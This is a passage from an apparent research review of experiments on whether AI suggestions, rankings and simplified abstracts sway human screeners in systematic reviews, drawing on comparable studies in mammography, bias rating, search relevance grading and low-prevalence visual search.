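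Long runs of identical suggestions occur in practice when a team sorts its records by rating, because the top of the list then contains mostly inclusion suggestions and the rest mostly exclusion suggestions. The disapproval arm therefore resembles the lower part of a sorted list, where a screener spends many hours, except that a real tool's exclusion suggestions are nearly always right there. A screener who learns this from experience might defer to the tool more than the Utrecht participants did.

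The Utrecht design shows each participant only inclusion suggestions or only exclusion suggestions, so it can measure deference to each kind separately, without errors in one kind affecting trust in the other. In the alarm experiments by Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, false red cues seemed to damage people's trust in the green ones. Screeners who use a real tool see both kinds of suggestion, and many of the inclusion suggestions are wrong. The Utrecht experiments may therefore overstate deference to exclusion suggestions in a tool that produces many false alarms.

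Real tools also give screeners more to check than a bare approval or disapproval. The plugin by Kataoka and colleagues gives reasons and highlights passages, and AISysRev, by Huotala and colleagues, shows verdicts from several models. A screener might notice that a highlighted passage does not support the verdict, or that one of three models gives a different verdict from the others. But a fluent reason may persuade someone who would have ignored an unexplained verdict, so the effect in these tools could be weaker or stronger than in the experiments.

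### Why journal names had less influence

Journal prestige had only a limited influence in the Utrecht experiments. *Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* reports that this influence appeared mainly when irrelevant abstracts carried a prestigious journal's name, which led participants to include them wrongly.

Imprecise measurement probably does not explain the weak effect. Each participant saw all three kinds of journal label, so the researchers could compare each person's decisions across labels. This removes the differences between strict and lenient screeners, which add noise to the comparison of AI arms.

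A better explanation is that the two cues provide different kinds of information. A journal's name may indicate the quality of a paper, but a study in a famous journal can still have the wrong population for the review. An AI appraisal is a direct recommendation to include or exclude the record. The contrast therefore does not show that people give more authority to an AI than to a prestigious journal. To test that, researchers would need to attribute the same recommendation to different sources, such as an AI, an experienced reviewer and a program that participants know chooses at random.

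Such a test would also examine the claim that the effect is an "authority bias". People might follow an appraisal because they defer to the AI's authority, because they think the appraisal is informative, or because following it saves effort. All three motives would produce the same shift in inclusion rates. If participants followed a verdict they knew to be random, neither the AI's authority nor the verdict's information could explain their behavior.

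The weak effect of journal names agrees with research on peer review. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* covers six experiments, each in a different discipline, on whether an author's country and institution affect ratings of an abstract. The evidence of bias was weak and inconsistent, and the analysis indicated that any effect must be small. People judging abstracts evidently do not follow every sign of status, which makes the consistent response to AI appraisals more notable.

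The journal result is also slight evidence that positive cues might influence screeners more than negative ones, but it is too weak to predict how people respond to AI cues. Prestigious names led to wrong inclusions, while the summary mentions no comparable loss of relevant abstracts with non-prestigious names. However, most journals are not prestigious, so an ordinary name gives little reason to exclude a paper, whereas an AI's disapproval explicitly suggests excluding it.

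### Clinicians with and without LEADS

*A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes LEADS, made by training the small open-weight model Mistral-7B on data from 21,335 systematic reviews. It also reports a pilot with 15 clinicians. Each clinician received ten review topics from their own specialty, each with 30 candidate records from which they had to select ten for inclusion. The clinicians worked alone on a randomly assigned half of their topics and could consult LEADS on the other half.

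LEADS rates a record separately on the review's population, intervention, comparison and outcome. It labels each criterion yes, partial, uncertain or no, with a short reason. These labels count as 1, 0.5, 0 and −1, and their average is the record's overall score. A record with the right population and intervention, an uncertain comparison and the wrong outcome would score (1 + 1 + 0 − 1) ÷ 4, or 0.25.

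Clinicians with LEADS received a spreadsheet that ranked the 30 records and gave each one a score and four detailed judgements with reasons. Clinicians working alone received the records in shuffled order, according to the preprint by Wang and colleagues. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effects of the ranking, scores, judgements and reasons on the clinicians.

Average recall was 0.81 with LEADS and 0.78 without it. The average time per topic fell from 580 to 449 seconds, or from about 19 to 15 seconds per record. The preprint reported results from 14 clinicians, with a recall of 0.77 without LEADS and a time saving of 22.6%. The published article gives the saving as 20.8%, although its times are the same as the preprint's and work out to 22.6%.

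The pilot's evidence is much stronger for the time saved than for the gain in recall. With 75 topics in each arm and at most ten relevant records per topic, each recall figure is based on no more than 750 relevant records. A simple 95% interval for the difference in recall runs from about −1 to +7 percentage points, and the true interval is probably wider because decisions by the same clinician on the same topic are not independent. The results are therefore compatible with either a useful gain in recall or no gain.

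Even a precise figure for average recall would not show whether clinicians deferred to LEADS, because the relevant records it helped them find offset those it led them to drop. At ten relevant records per topic, the reported gain is 0.3 of a record. Average recall would be 0.81 whether LEADS helped clinicians find 0.3 more records per topic and led them to drop none, or helped them find 1.3 more and led them to drop one. In the second case, clinicians would have wrongly dropped 75 relevant records over the 75 topics because of its advice.

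The account of the user study does not include recall for LEADS alone on the same lists. That figure would help show whether the clinicians rejected a good deal of correct advice, as a recall of 0.90 would imply, or corrected many of LEADS's mistakes, as 0.70 would imply.

Wang and colleagues report that clinicians excluded nearly all of the records that LEADS excluded, and they regard this as a sign that LEADS is reliable. But high agreement on exclusions would be normal even if LEADS had no influence, because clinicians who choose ten records out of 30 must exclude the other 20. If exactly ten records were relevant, a clinician working alone with 78% recall would exclude 89% of the irrelevant ones.

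The agreement figures also leave out the records on which influence matters most. According to its caption, the preprint's table counts scores of 0.75 or more as inclusions and scores of −0.5 or less as exclusions, which omits every record in between. The caption doesn't mention separating clinicians who saw the assessments from those who did not, so the table may combine independent agreement with deference.

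The clinicians' comments suggest that they did rely on the scores. They said LEADS was especially useful for quickly excluding records scored −1 and safely including those scored 1, while records with intermediate scores still needed a closer look. This suggests that they deferred to LEADS most at both ends of the scale, but it does not show which end influenced them more.

The fastest topics provide similar evidence. On topics that took under three minutes, clinicians spent less than six seconds per record on average, too little to read most abstracts. Recall on these topics was 0.9 with LEADS and 0.8 without it. Clinicians with LEADS could have worked that fast by accepting its scores. Those without it may have relied on titles or had easier topics.

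Wang and colleagues treat longer topics as harder, and report a bigger gain on those that took over 15 minutes (recall of 0.89 with LEADS and 0.76 without it). This gain is less informative than it appears, because LEADS itself shortened the work. At the average saving, a topic that takes 15 minutes without LEADS would take less than 12 with it, so the over-15-minute category probably contains different topics in the two arms. Clinicians who spent over 15 minutes despite having LEADS may also have been those who checked it most carefully.

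A more direct test would compare how often clinicians chose relevant records with low LEADS scores, and irrelevant records with high ones, when they could and could not see the scores. This would require running LEADS on the topics that clinicians had screened alone, which would take little work because the records already exist.

The pilot is probably too small to give a precise answer. If LEADS wrongly gave a low score to one relevant record in ten, each arm would contain at most 75 such records, and the margin of error for the difference between the arms could be as large as 16 percentage points. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025) measured how often people followed or overrode AI recommendations, but in creative evaluation rather than abstract screening.

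### How a quota of ten hides asymmetry

The LEADS pilot also could not have shown whether AI suggestions make people exclude more studies overall, even with thousands of clinicians, because it fixed the number of selections.

Suppose a topic has ten relevant records, and a clinician working alone would choose eight of them and two irrelevant ones. LEADS gives one of the eight a low score, so the clinician drops it and must choose another record to get back to ten. If the replacement is one of the two relevant records the clinician had missed, recall stays at 0.8. If it is irrelevant, recall falls to 0.7 and the number of wrong inclusions rises from two to three. In ordinary screening, the clinician would not have to replace the dropped record, so the number of inclusions would fall.

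With ten relevant records and ten selections, every relevant record that the clinician misses leaves a place for an irrelevant one. The number of wrong exclusions therefore always equals the number of wrong inclusions. If H is the share of relevant records chosen, the share of irrelevant records chosen must be

F = (10 − 10H) ÷ 20 = (1 − H) ÷ 2

because the list has 20 irrelevant records. At a recall of 0.78, F is 0.11. At 0.81, it is 0.095.

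In signal detection terms, discrimination (d′) rises from 2.00 to 2.19, while the threshold (c) barely moves, from 0.23 to 0.22. The quota almost guarantees a stable threshold. Even if every clinician became much more suspicious of low-scoring records, each would still have to choose ten, so the total number chosen would not change.

The quota also makes the AI's complete answer easy to copy. Clinicians with LEADS received a ranked list and had to choose ten records, so they could take the top ten. A screener in an ordinary review has no quota and must decide about each record separately.

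The preprint's methods section is less strict than the main text: clinicians could select "up to 10" of the 30 records, and up to ten of the 30 belonged to the original review. If clinicians thought they could choose fewer than ten, LEADS could have changed how many they selected, and a fall in that number would suggest a higher threshold. Recall would not show this change because it does not count wrong inclusions. For a topic with only six relevant records, a clinician who selected ten would wrongly include at least four but could still reach a recall of 1.0.

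Up to a third of the records in the pilot were relevant, so exclusion suggestions had less support than they would at low prevalence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that 30 candidates are far fewer than the thousands in real screening, and they expect the time savings to grow with longer lists. People who screen thousands of records may well save time by reading fewer of the low-scoring ones.

### Simplified abstracts without a suggestion

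In *The Promise and Challenges of Using LLMs to Accelerate the Screening Process*, Huotala, Ralph and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to rewrite abstracts so that a high-school student could understand them. Screeners read the rewritten abstracts but received no score, rank or recommendation, so deference to an AI suggestion could not explain any change in their decisions.

The participants were 13 master's students and 16 researchers at a Finnish university. Each judged 20 papers from an earlier review of time pressure in software engineering, ten of which the review had included. The team chose papers that were hard to judge. Every abstract mentioned time pressure or something similar, but the excluded papers mentioned it only as motivation or meant a different concept. Each participant read ten original and ten simplified abstracts. The team used mirrored sets, so about half of the participants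 saw each version of a given paper.

Accuracy was 69% with both the simplified and the original abstracts, and confidence was almost identical. The simplified abstracts took about 76 seconds each, compared with 86 for the originals. The paper also gives the number of inclusions and exclusions for each abstract, and the totals make it less clear that the rewriting had no effect on decisions.

| Version | Relevant papers kept | Irrelevant papers kept | Correct decisions |
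|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 87 of 144 (60%) | 32 of 146 (22%) | 201 of 290 (69%) |
| Simplified abstract | 96 of 146 (66%) | 40 of 144 (28%) | 200 of 290 (69%) |

Participants included more papers, both relevant and irrelevant, when they read simplified abstracts. They told the two apart about equally well with either version (d′ was 1.04 for the originals and 1.00 for the simplified abstracts), but the response criterion c fell from 0.26 to 0.09. The extra correct and incorrect inclusions cancelled out in overall accuracy. The shift could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the change in the overall inclusion rate runs from a fall of about 2 percentage points to a rise of about 14.

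The effect on some individual papers was much larger. For one irrelevant paper, 2 of 15 participants wanted to include it after reading the original abstract, compared with 10 of 14 who read the simplified one. Wrong inclusions of a second paper rose from 2 of 14 to 8 of 15, and those of a third from 1 of 15 to 5 of 14. Huotala and colleagues point to these three papers as a reason for caution. However, wrong inclusions of several other irrelevant papers fell with the simplified abstracts.

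The instructions to the model may explain some of the wrong inclusions. The team required every simplified abstract to mention the time-related term from the original, and prompted the model again when it left the term out. In a short text for teenagers, a passing remark about deadlines can easily become one of the main points, which could make an irrelevant paper appear to meet the review's main criterion.

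Explanations and highlighted passages in screening tools might have a similar effect, even if the tool hides its verdict. An experiment that compares "verdict and reasons" with "no AI" cannot separate deference to the verdict from the effect of the accompanying text. It would need a third condition in which screeners see the passages without the verdict.

Without any suggestion, participants in the Finnish study leaned towards exclusion. After reading the original abstracts, they dropped 40% of the relevant papers but kept only 22% of the irrelevant ones. The majority vote on each paper, taken over both versions of the abstract, differed from the original review on three papers, all of them wrongly excluded. On difficult abstracts like these, a correct suggestion to include a paper could often have corrected a mistake. A wrong suggestion to exclude one could still have led participants to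 drop relevant papers from the 60% that they kept.

The mirrored design would suit a test of whether inclusion and exclusion suggestions differ in how strongly they sway decisions. Researchers could show each paper with no suggestion to a third of the participants, with an inclusion suggestion to another third, and with an exclusion suggestion to the rest. Each person would then see a mixture of right and wrong suggestions, as in a real tool. With the 580 decisions in the Finnish experiment, each of the six combinations of suggestion condition and paper relevance would have about 97 decisions, and a comparison between two conditions would have a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points. A margin of 5 points would need about 4,600 decisions, or 230 people judging 20 abstracts each. Allowing for differences between people and papers would raise the number of people somewhat, but it would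 still be well below the 977 who took part at Utrecht.

### Comparisons of whole workflows

Other recent studies compare screening with and without AI, but they vary the whole workflow, not just what the screener sees. *Human, AI, or Both?* compares dual-human, hybrid human-AI and AI-only screening of 4,252 records, with an independent person adjudicating in each case. It concludes that AI should support reviewers but not replace them, because relevant articles could otherwise be missed.

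Dual-human and hybrid screening can give different results even if nobody defers to the AI. Suppose that each person has a sensitivity of 85% and the AI has one of 90%, that their mistakes are unrelated, and that the team keeps a record if either screener includes it. Two people would keep 97.75% of relevant records, and a person with an AI partner would keep 98.5%. The human screener makes the same decisions in both workflows, so the whole difference comes from replacing the second person's decisions with the AI's. If the human screener saw the AI's decisions and deferred to them, the advantage would shrink, but one could not tell from the combined sensitivity how much of the change came from deference.

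Individual differences are a problem in very small comparisons. In 2024, two British government departments commissioned the Behavioural Insights Team, a research organisation, to compare a rapid review produced with AI tools to one produced without them. Two researchers worked separately on the same question, with the same briefing and inclusion criteria, but only one used AI. Any difference in their selections could have come from the AI or from differences between the two researchers. In the Finnish experiment, participants judged 14 of the 20 papers correctly on average, while the best judged 19 correctly, and AI suggestions did not cause that gap.

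## Experiments on similar judgements

The screening experiments do not establish how often people follow wrong suggestions, or whether a wrong suggestion to exclude does more harm than a wrong suggestion to include. Experiments on related tasks can partly answer these questions. Their participants judged the quality of clinical trials, graded search results, checked figures in company reports or looked for cancers in mammograms.

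### How often experts overrule a suggestion

RobotReviewer is a program that uses the report of a clinical trial to assess the trial's risk of bias, the chance that flaws in the method distorted the result. It rates four aspects of the method, such as whether participants knew which treatment they received, as "low" or "high or unclear" risk, and highlights the passages that support each rating.

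Soboczenski, Trikalinos and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials*, asked 41 volunteers to rate four trial reports each for bias. Two-thirds of the volunteers had completed at least five systematic reviews. For two of each volunteer's reports, chosen at random, a machine-learning program had already filled in its ratings and highlights, and the volunteers rated the other two from scratch. They left 301 of the program's 328 ratings (92%) unchanged.

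Most of the volunteers probably considered the program's suggestions before accepting them. They edited or replaced the highlighted passages for 126 of the ratings, and spent an average of over 12 minutes on each aided report. But the acceptance rate also includes ratings they would have reached alone. As with LEADS, the researchers could estimate that share by running the program on the reports that volunteers rated unaided. If its ratings, which the volunteers wouldn't see, matched theirs 80% of the time, deference would explain the remaining 12 points or so of the acceptance rate. The paper reports changes only for the aided reports.

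*Automating risk of bias assessment in systematic reviews* (Jardim, Rose and colleagues, 2022) tested the program in two real reviews at the Norwegian Institute of Public Health. Six reviewers assessed 26 trials, most of them randomly assigned to one of two versions of the software. The researchers also planned a comparison with unaided work, but the project leaders did not want it. The reviewers read the program's ratings, gave their own and then agreed on a final rating in pairs. They accepted 83% of the program's ratings (133 of 160) and 81% of each other's (130 of 160), and experience made no clear difference.

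Both reviewers had read the same machine ratings, so their agreement was not independent and is a poor benchmark. The final rating also served as the correct answer, so a machine error that both reviewers accepted would count as correct. The program rated 8 of the 160 questions as low risk when the final rating was "unclear" or "high". These errors correspond to wrong exclusion suggestions in abstract screening, and the count includes only those that someone noticed.

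The reviewers were still selective about which ratings they accepted. Of their 27 corrections to the program, 13 were about whether the people who measured the outcomes knew which treatment each patient had received. The reviewers corrected each other least on this question. Apparently they had a shared understanding of it and overruled the program when its rating conflicted with that understanding.

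The participants in these two studies are the closest to real screeners, but rating risk of bias is a more forgiving task than screening. High or unclear risk is common, and a wrong rating changes a trial's weight in the review without removing it. Reviewers also have the whole paper and several minutes to read it, while screeners who spend 15 or 20 seconds on an abstract have less chance to find a reason to disagree with the AI's suggestion.

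Grading search results is closer to abstract screening, and one study comes nearer to isolating the influence of a label. At the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US standards institute NIST runs to evaluate search systems, assessors grade passages from 0 (non-relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of working. For 27 topics, assessors graded every passage without AI. For 29 others, a language model first removed the passages it classed as non-relevant, and assessors graded the rest without seeing its grades. For another 30, the model removed passages in the same way, but assessors saw the model's grade for each remaining passage, with the passages sorted by grade.

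The last two procedures differ only in whether the assessors saw the model's grades. The model had graded every passage they read at least "related", which amounts to a suggestion to include it. From the averages that Upadhyay and colleagues report, assessors rejected 28% of these passages when the grades were hidden and 24% when they were visible. Seeing the grades also brought the per-topic rankings of competing search systems based on human grades closer to those based on the model's grades, with the correlation rising from 0.62 to 0.72.

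Both differences are modest but in the direction deference would produce. The assessors chose their own topics, and no topic appeared under more than one procedure. When the researchers recalculated the correlations on random subsets of the topics, the ranges for the two procedures overlapped.

The professional assessors still rejected almost a quarter of the passages that the model had openly recommended. They had good reason to, because language models tend to grade passages more generously than people do, a problem that *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) examines. The study did not test whether they would overrule exclusion suggestions as readily, because nobody saw the passages that the model graded non-relevant, about 40% of the total. The task also differed from abstract screening, because relevance was common (people working without AI graded 47% of passages at least "related")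 and missing one passage hardly matters when the aim is to rank search systems.

### Which wrong suggestions people catch

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI suggestions so they could measure how often people follow wrong advice. They showed 2,784 people in the United States ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and participants accepted it or flagged it as incorrect.

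The researchers varied three things at random. The first three figures were either all right or all wrong. Half the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they flagged an error. Half could win a £0.75 bonus by finishing in the most accurate 10%. Only the last seven tables counted toward the results, four of which contained a wrong figure.

The typing requirement had the clearest effect. People who had to supply a correction flagged fewer figures, so they accepted more wrong ones and rejected fewer right ones. Accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and a regression that accounted for differences between participants showed no difference in accuracy. The extra work made people less willing to disagree but had little or no effect on their ability to tell right figures from wrong ones.

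Sysrev's auto-labeler makes disagreeing take more work in the same way. The result also supports the idea that screeners follow exclusion suggestions partly to avoid work. In screening, however, that work comes later, at the full-text stage, and someone else may do it.

Whether the AI's first three figures were all right or all wrong made no meaningful difference to later decisions. People who overlooked the early errors had no reason to lose trust in the AI, and Beck and colleagues describe no feedback that would have revealed those errors. Screeners also get little feedback, so a tool's early errors may not make them more cautious. The bonus had no meaningful effect either, perhaps because it was small and few could win it, or because participants were already trying.

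The kind of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of figures that appeared in the right place but broke the definitions in the instructions. The equivalent in screening is an abstract that contains all the right words but fails a criterion, such as the paper in the AISysRev trial that mentioned time pressure only as background. These percentages come from very few tables, and no group worked without suggestions, so many participants might have made the same mistakes alone.

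The catch rates should not apply to screening, because the participants were not specialists, both kinds of mistake had equal consequences for them, and more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong. A screener who sees one wrong exclusion suggestion among a hundred right ones has much less reason to check. The effect of the typing requirement is more likely to apply, because it depends on the interface.

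Expertise offers some protection against wrong advice, but not enough to rely on. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms were, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating in 79.7% of cases when the suggestion was right and in 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Part of each drop is due to right suggestions improving accuracy, so wrong suggestions probably lowered accuracy by less than this compared with working unaided.

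People can also follow wrong advice after reading the evidence correctly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, doctors training in radiology assigned each breast image to a category and then chose how to manage the patient. In 19.4% of the cases they categorised correctly, they still changed the patient's management to fit a wrong AI estimate. A screener might likewise see that an abstract probably meets the criteria but exclude it because the tool suggests doing so. Asking screeners to record a judgement on each criterion would therefore not necessarily protect the final decision.

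### A wrong "nothing here" and a wrong "something here"

Early mammography software marked suspicious areas on the image, so an unmarked image suggested that nothing was wrong. *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) studied what happened when the marks were wrong or missing. Twenty experienced readers examined 60 cases with the software's output, and 19 other readers examined the same cases without it. Half of the cases were cancers, which the researchers had chosen so that the software failed on 20 of the 30.

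| Type of case | Correct decisions with software | Correct decisions without software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, with false marks | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no marks | 94% | 88% |

On these figures, missing marks greatly reduced readers' accuracy, while false marks did not reduce it. But the readers with the software also did worse on cancers that it had marked correctly, and better on every kind of healthy case. They may simply have been less inclined to suspect cancer than the other readers, since the researchers recruited the second group later and could not assign readers at random. The 9-point gap on correctly marked cancers roughly indicates the size of that difference. The gap on unmarked cancers was 25 points, or 21 after the researchers excluded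 six cancers that were probably invisible on the images.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest that the readers had learned to discount the software's marks, because an average case had about two, and to treat an unmarked image as reassuring. In the alarm experiment by Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, students stopped using the all-clear cue after frequent false alarms. Unlike those students, the mammogram readers got no feedback on each image and knew from an earlier trial that the software found most cancers. Screeners who use a language model instructed to include when in doubt would be in a similar position to the mammogram readers, seeing many false inclusion suggestions and coming to trust the exclusions.

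A tool can state an exclusion suggestion, as Rayyan does with a thumb down, or leave it implied. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, compared these approaches in four experiments with 152 people who were not radiologists, each of whom judged 300 mammograms, 10% of which contained a cancer. In two experiments, a message appeared only when the software suspected cancer. In the other two, every image carried a message, such as "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Absent".

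The software correctly classified two-thirds of the cancers and two-thirds of the healthy images. A positive message therefore doubled the odds of cancer. A negative message halved them, and so did silence, so stating the negative message openly added no information. Positive and negative cues were equally informative, although only 20 of the 110 positive messages were right, compared with 180 of the 190 negative ones.

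Participants nevertheless missed more cancers when every image carried a message, and their false alarms did not decrease. Wrong positive messages caused false alarms about as often whether or not the other images carried a message.

This is useful evidence against showing explicit exclusion suggestions, and the prevalence is closer to that of abstract screening than in most such studies. But the comparison is between separate experiments, none of which included a group without the software, so the results cannot show whether the positive or the negative messages moved people further from their own judgement. In one experiment, participants missed more cancers with the message "Cancer Likely" than with no message, which Patterson and Kunar could not explain.

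*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) shows, at first sight, a large asymmetry in how radiologists changed their assessments when they used AI. Three Swedish radiologists divided up 758 mammograms, half of them with cancer, so that two people read each one. They read them first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with it. The first readers changed 66 assessments from positive to negative and two from negative to positive. The second reader changed 102 to negative and four to positive. About a third of the changes to negative were wrong.

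After the radiologists had discussed the cases that either reader flagged, sensitivity was lower with AI than without it (75% versus 81%), but specificity was higher (86% versus 67%). The share of correct decisions rose from 74% to 80% with AI, even though the radiologists found 23 fewer cancers. The screener in the earlier example who deferred mostly to exclusion suggestions was also more accurate overall but missed more targets.

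Much of the asymmetry comes from the settings. The AI used a strict threshold meant for ordinary screening and flagged 36% of the mammograms, while the radiologists, working alone on a set full of cancers, flagged 59%. The AI therefore had far more opportunities to change a positive assessment to a negative one than the reverse. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues give changes as a share of all positive or all negative assessments, not of disagreements with the AI, so the two rates can't be compared fairly. Real breast screening also finds cancer in fewer than 1% of cases, according to *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*. Cancers there are thus even rarer than relevant records in most reviews.

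Wrong positive cues can sway beginners just as much. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans with and without AI marks. On scans with false marks, inexperienced readers called 7 of 30 unremarkable, compared with 19 of 30 when they saw no marks. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable either way. Students recruited to screen for a review might therefore defer to AI suggestions both to include and to exclude abstracts.

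Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, had 121 people without lending expertise decide on 12 loan applications with advice from an AI. The advice was wrong on four applications, twice in favour of lending and twice against. One group also saw the profit or loss that the AI predicted. When the AI predicted a loss, this group followed the advice 80.6% of the time, compared with 70.7% for people who saw the advice alone. Seeing a predicted profit made little difference. The study was a pilot, and the result could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

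Advice not to lend resembles a suggestion to exclude a record, but refusing a loan avoids a loss, while excluding a record risks the more serious screening mistake. If people follow advice meant to prevent a loss, screeners might respond more to a suggestion to include a record they could otherwise miss.

Medical images also differ from abstracts in that a reader has to find an abnormality before judging it, and may stop looking if the software has marked nothing. A screener has only a short text to read, so some of the harm from missing marks may not occur in screening. But *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* found in one experiment that a wrong cue also made people more likely to mistake a cancer for a harmless mass. They had already seen the mass and misjudged it, an error that could happen just as easily with an abstract.

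### When people reject good advice

People can also go wrong by rejecting good advice. Gomez, Breininger and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals*, asked 87 optometrists whether patients with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, needed to see a specialist within three months, within a year or not at present. Each optometrist judged five patients without AI and fifteen with it. The AI was correct for four in five patients.

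The optometrists were right 51% of the time alone and 58% to 62% of the time with the AI, depending on how it explained its advice. They would have been right 80% of the time if they had always followed the advice. They fell short of that because they rejected correct advice, which they followed only 71% to 78% of the time, judging by the overall agreement rates. They followed wrong advice 77% to 92% of the time. With every type of explanation, they were at least as likely to follow the AI when it was wrong as when it was right.

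Each type of explanation came with only one wrong recommendation, so the figures for wrong advice depend heavily on which patients the researchers chose. Most of the wrong advice overstated the urgency, which makes it closer to a wrong inclusion suggestion than a wrong exclusion. Otherwise, the decision is a good match for abstract screening because a non-specialist professional decides from a short summary whether a case goes on to a fuller examination, and an unnecessary referral does less harm than a missed one. However, nine of the 20 patients needed a referral, so the task lacked the long run of negatives that screeners face.

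Participants in the loan study showed a similar weakness, rejecting about 18% of the correct recommendations and following about 65% of the wrong ones. Their accuracy was 66%, no better than the AI's 67%. In *Bias in the Loop*, only 21% of participants accepted a correct figure that required knowledge of two methods of counting emissions. Participants sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures.

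Reviewers sometimes accept suggestions from a tool they distrust. The Norwegian reviewers accepted RobotReviewer's ratings as often as they accepted their colleagues', but even after seeing this result, they did not want to add the program to their procedures. Screeners' opinions of a tool may therefore be a poor guide to how much it influences them.

In abstract screening, a screener loses a relevant record by rejecting a correct inclusion suggestion or by following a wrong exclusion suggestion. In the earlier example of 1,000 records, ignoring every inclusion suggestion would lose more relevant records than accepting every exclusion suggestion.

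## What a relevance ranking does to decisions

When a tool shows only a ranking, as ASReview ordinarily does, a position near the top weakly suggests including a record, and one near the bottom suggests excluding it. Because the tool gives no explicit verdict to follow or reject, researchers can detect deference to the ranking only by showing people the same record at different positions and comparing their decisions.

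The closest experiments come from search engine testing, where assessors grade documents for relevance, and from psychological research on how people search for rare targets. The results from these two fields suggest opposite effects.

### Contrast and expectation

Eisenberg and Barry (1988), in *Order effects*, randomly assigned people to read 15 document descriptions either from most to least relevant or from least to most. The order changed the scores they gave. According to Sakai, Tao and Zeng (2022), in *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation*, the readers avoided extreme scores early on, perhaps to save them for later, so those who began with the best documents underrated them. Huang and Wang (2004), in *The influence of document presentation order and number of documents judged*, found order effects with 15 to 60 documents but none with 5 or 75, and suspected that readers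 of the longest set were too tired to respond carefully. Both experiments used seven-point ratings, whereas a screener who can only include or exclude has no extreme scores to save.

A later experiment is more relevant to long lists. In *The effect of threshold priming and need for cognition on relevance calibration*, Scholer, Kelly and colleagues (2013) gave people 48 documents on a topic, varied whether the first 20 were of high, medium or low relevance, and compared the ratings of the other 28. According to *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024), people who started with low-relevance documents tended to rate the later ones higher. They had apparently set their standard by what they had already read.

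In a ranked list, this contrast would make a borderline record look weak among the strong records at the top and promising after a hundred irrelevant ones. Screeners would therefore be stricter early and more lenient late, which is the opposite of the AI cue's direction. The effect may fade, since Scholer and colleagues argue that people readjust their standards as they meet more varied documents.

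Research on rare targets predicts the reverse. In a simulated baggage check by Wolfe and colleagues (2007), people missed a much larger share of weapons when the proportion of bags containing one fell from 50% to 2%, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose by 1.8 standard deviations (95% interval 1.5 to 2.1), while their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported larger effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

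Caruso and colleagues also describe a model in which people give up searching sooner when targets are rare. The equivalent in screening would be to stop reading an abstract before reaching the decisive sentence.

The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Screeners don't get this feedback, and without it the effect can reverse. Levari (2018) showed people dots ranging from purple to blue and found that they began to call purplish dots blue as blue dots became rarer. The same happened when people judged whether research proposals were unethical, a task that resembles applying eligibility criteria to a text. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) reports both effects in the same 51 people when the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%. They became stricter about what counted as blue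 when they received feedback and more lenient when they did not.

The participants who grew more lenient did not know how rare the targets had become, whereas screeners using a ranking expect fewer relevant records as they go on. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) reviews experiments in which people received no feedback but knew that targets were rare. They still showed the low-prevalence effect, missing a larger share of targets than people do when targets are common. On this evidence, screeners should become stricter towards the end of the list.

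In their own experiment, Lyu and colleagues asked novices and medical professionals to pick out abnormal blood cells, without telling them how common these were. Both groups became stricter about calling a cell abnormal when they received feedback and abnormal cells became rarer, though the professionals changed less. Novices who started with feedback then kept their strict threshold in the next block, even though half the cells were abnormal again. A screener who goes straight from the end of one ranked list to the top of another might also start too strict.

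None of these psychological experiments used abstracts. The best evidence on text comes from Sakai, Tao and Zeng, who collected eight relevance labels for each of 32,375 pairs of a search topic and a web page. Four labels came from assessors who saw the pages in ranked order, and four from assessors who saw them in random order. Ranked order tended to make assessors favour pages that many search engines had placed near the top. Both groups judged the same pages, so page quality cannot explain the difference. The result fits an expectation effect better than a contrast effect. Assessors took about the same time per page in both orders.

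In a smaller follow-up, *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments*, Sakai, Tao and colleagues guarded better against assessors' expectations by not telling them whether pages were in ranked or random order. The assessors, who had written the search topics, marked 31.0% of pages as relevant in ranked order and 30.5% in random order. These similar totals do not rule out an order effect, because overrating early pages and underrating late ones could cancel out. Nearly a third of the pages were relevant, so the assessors also had few of the long runs of irrelevant records that screeners face.

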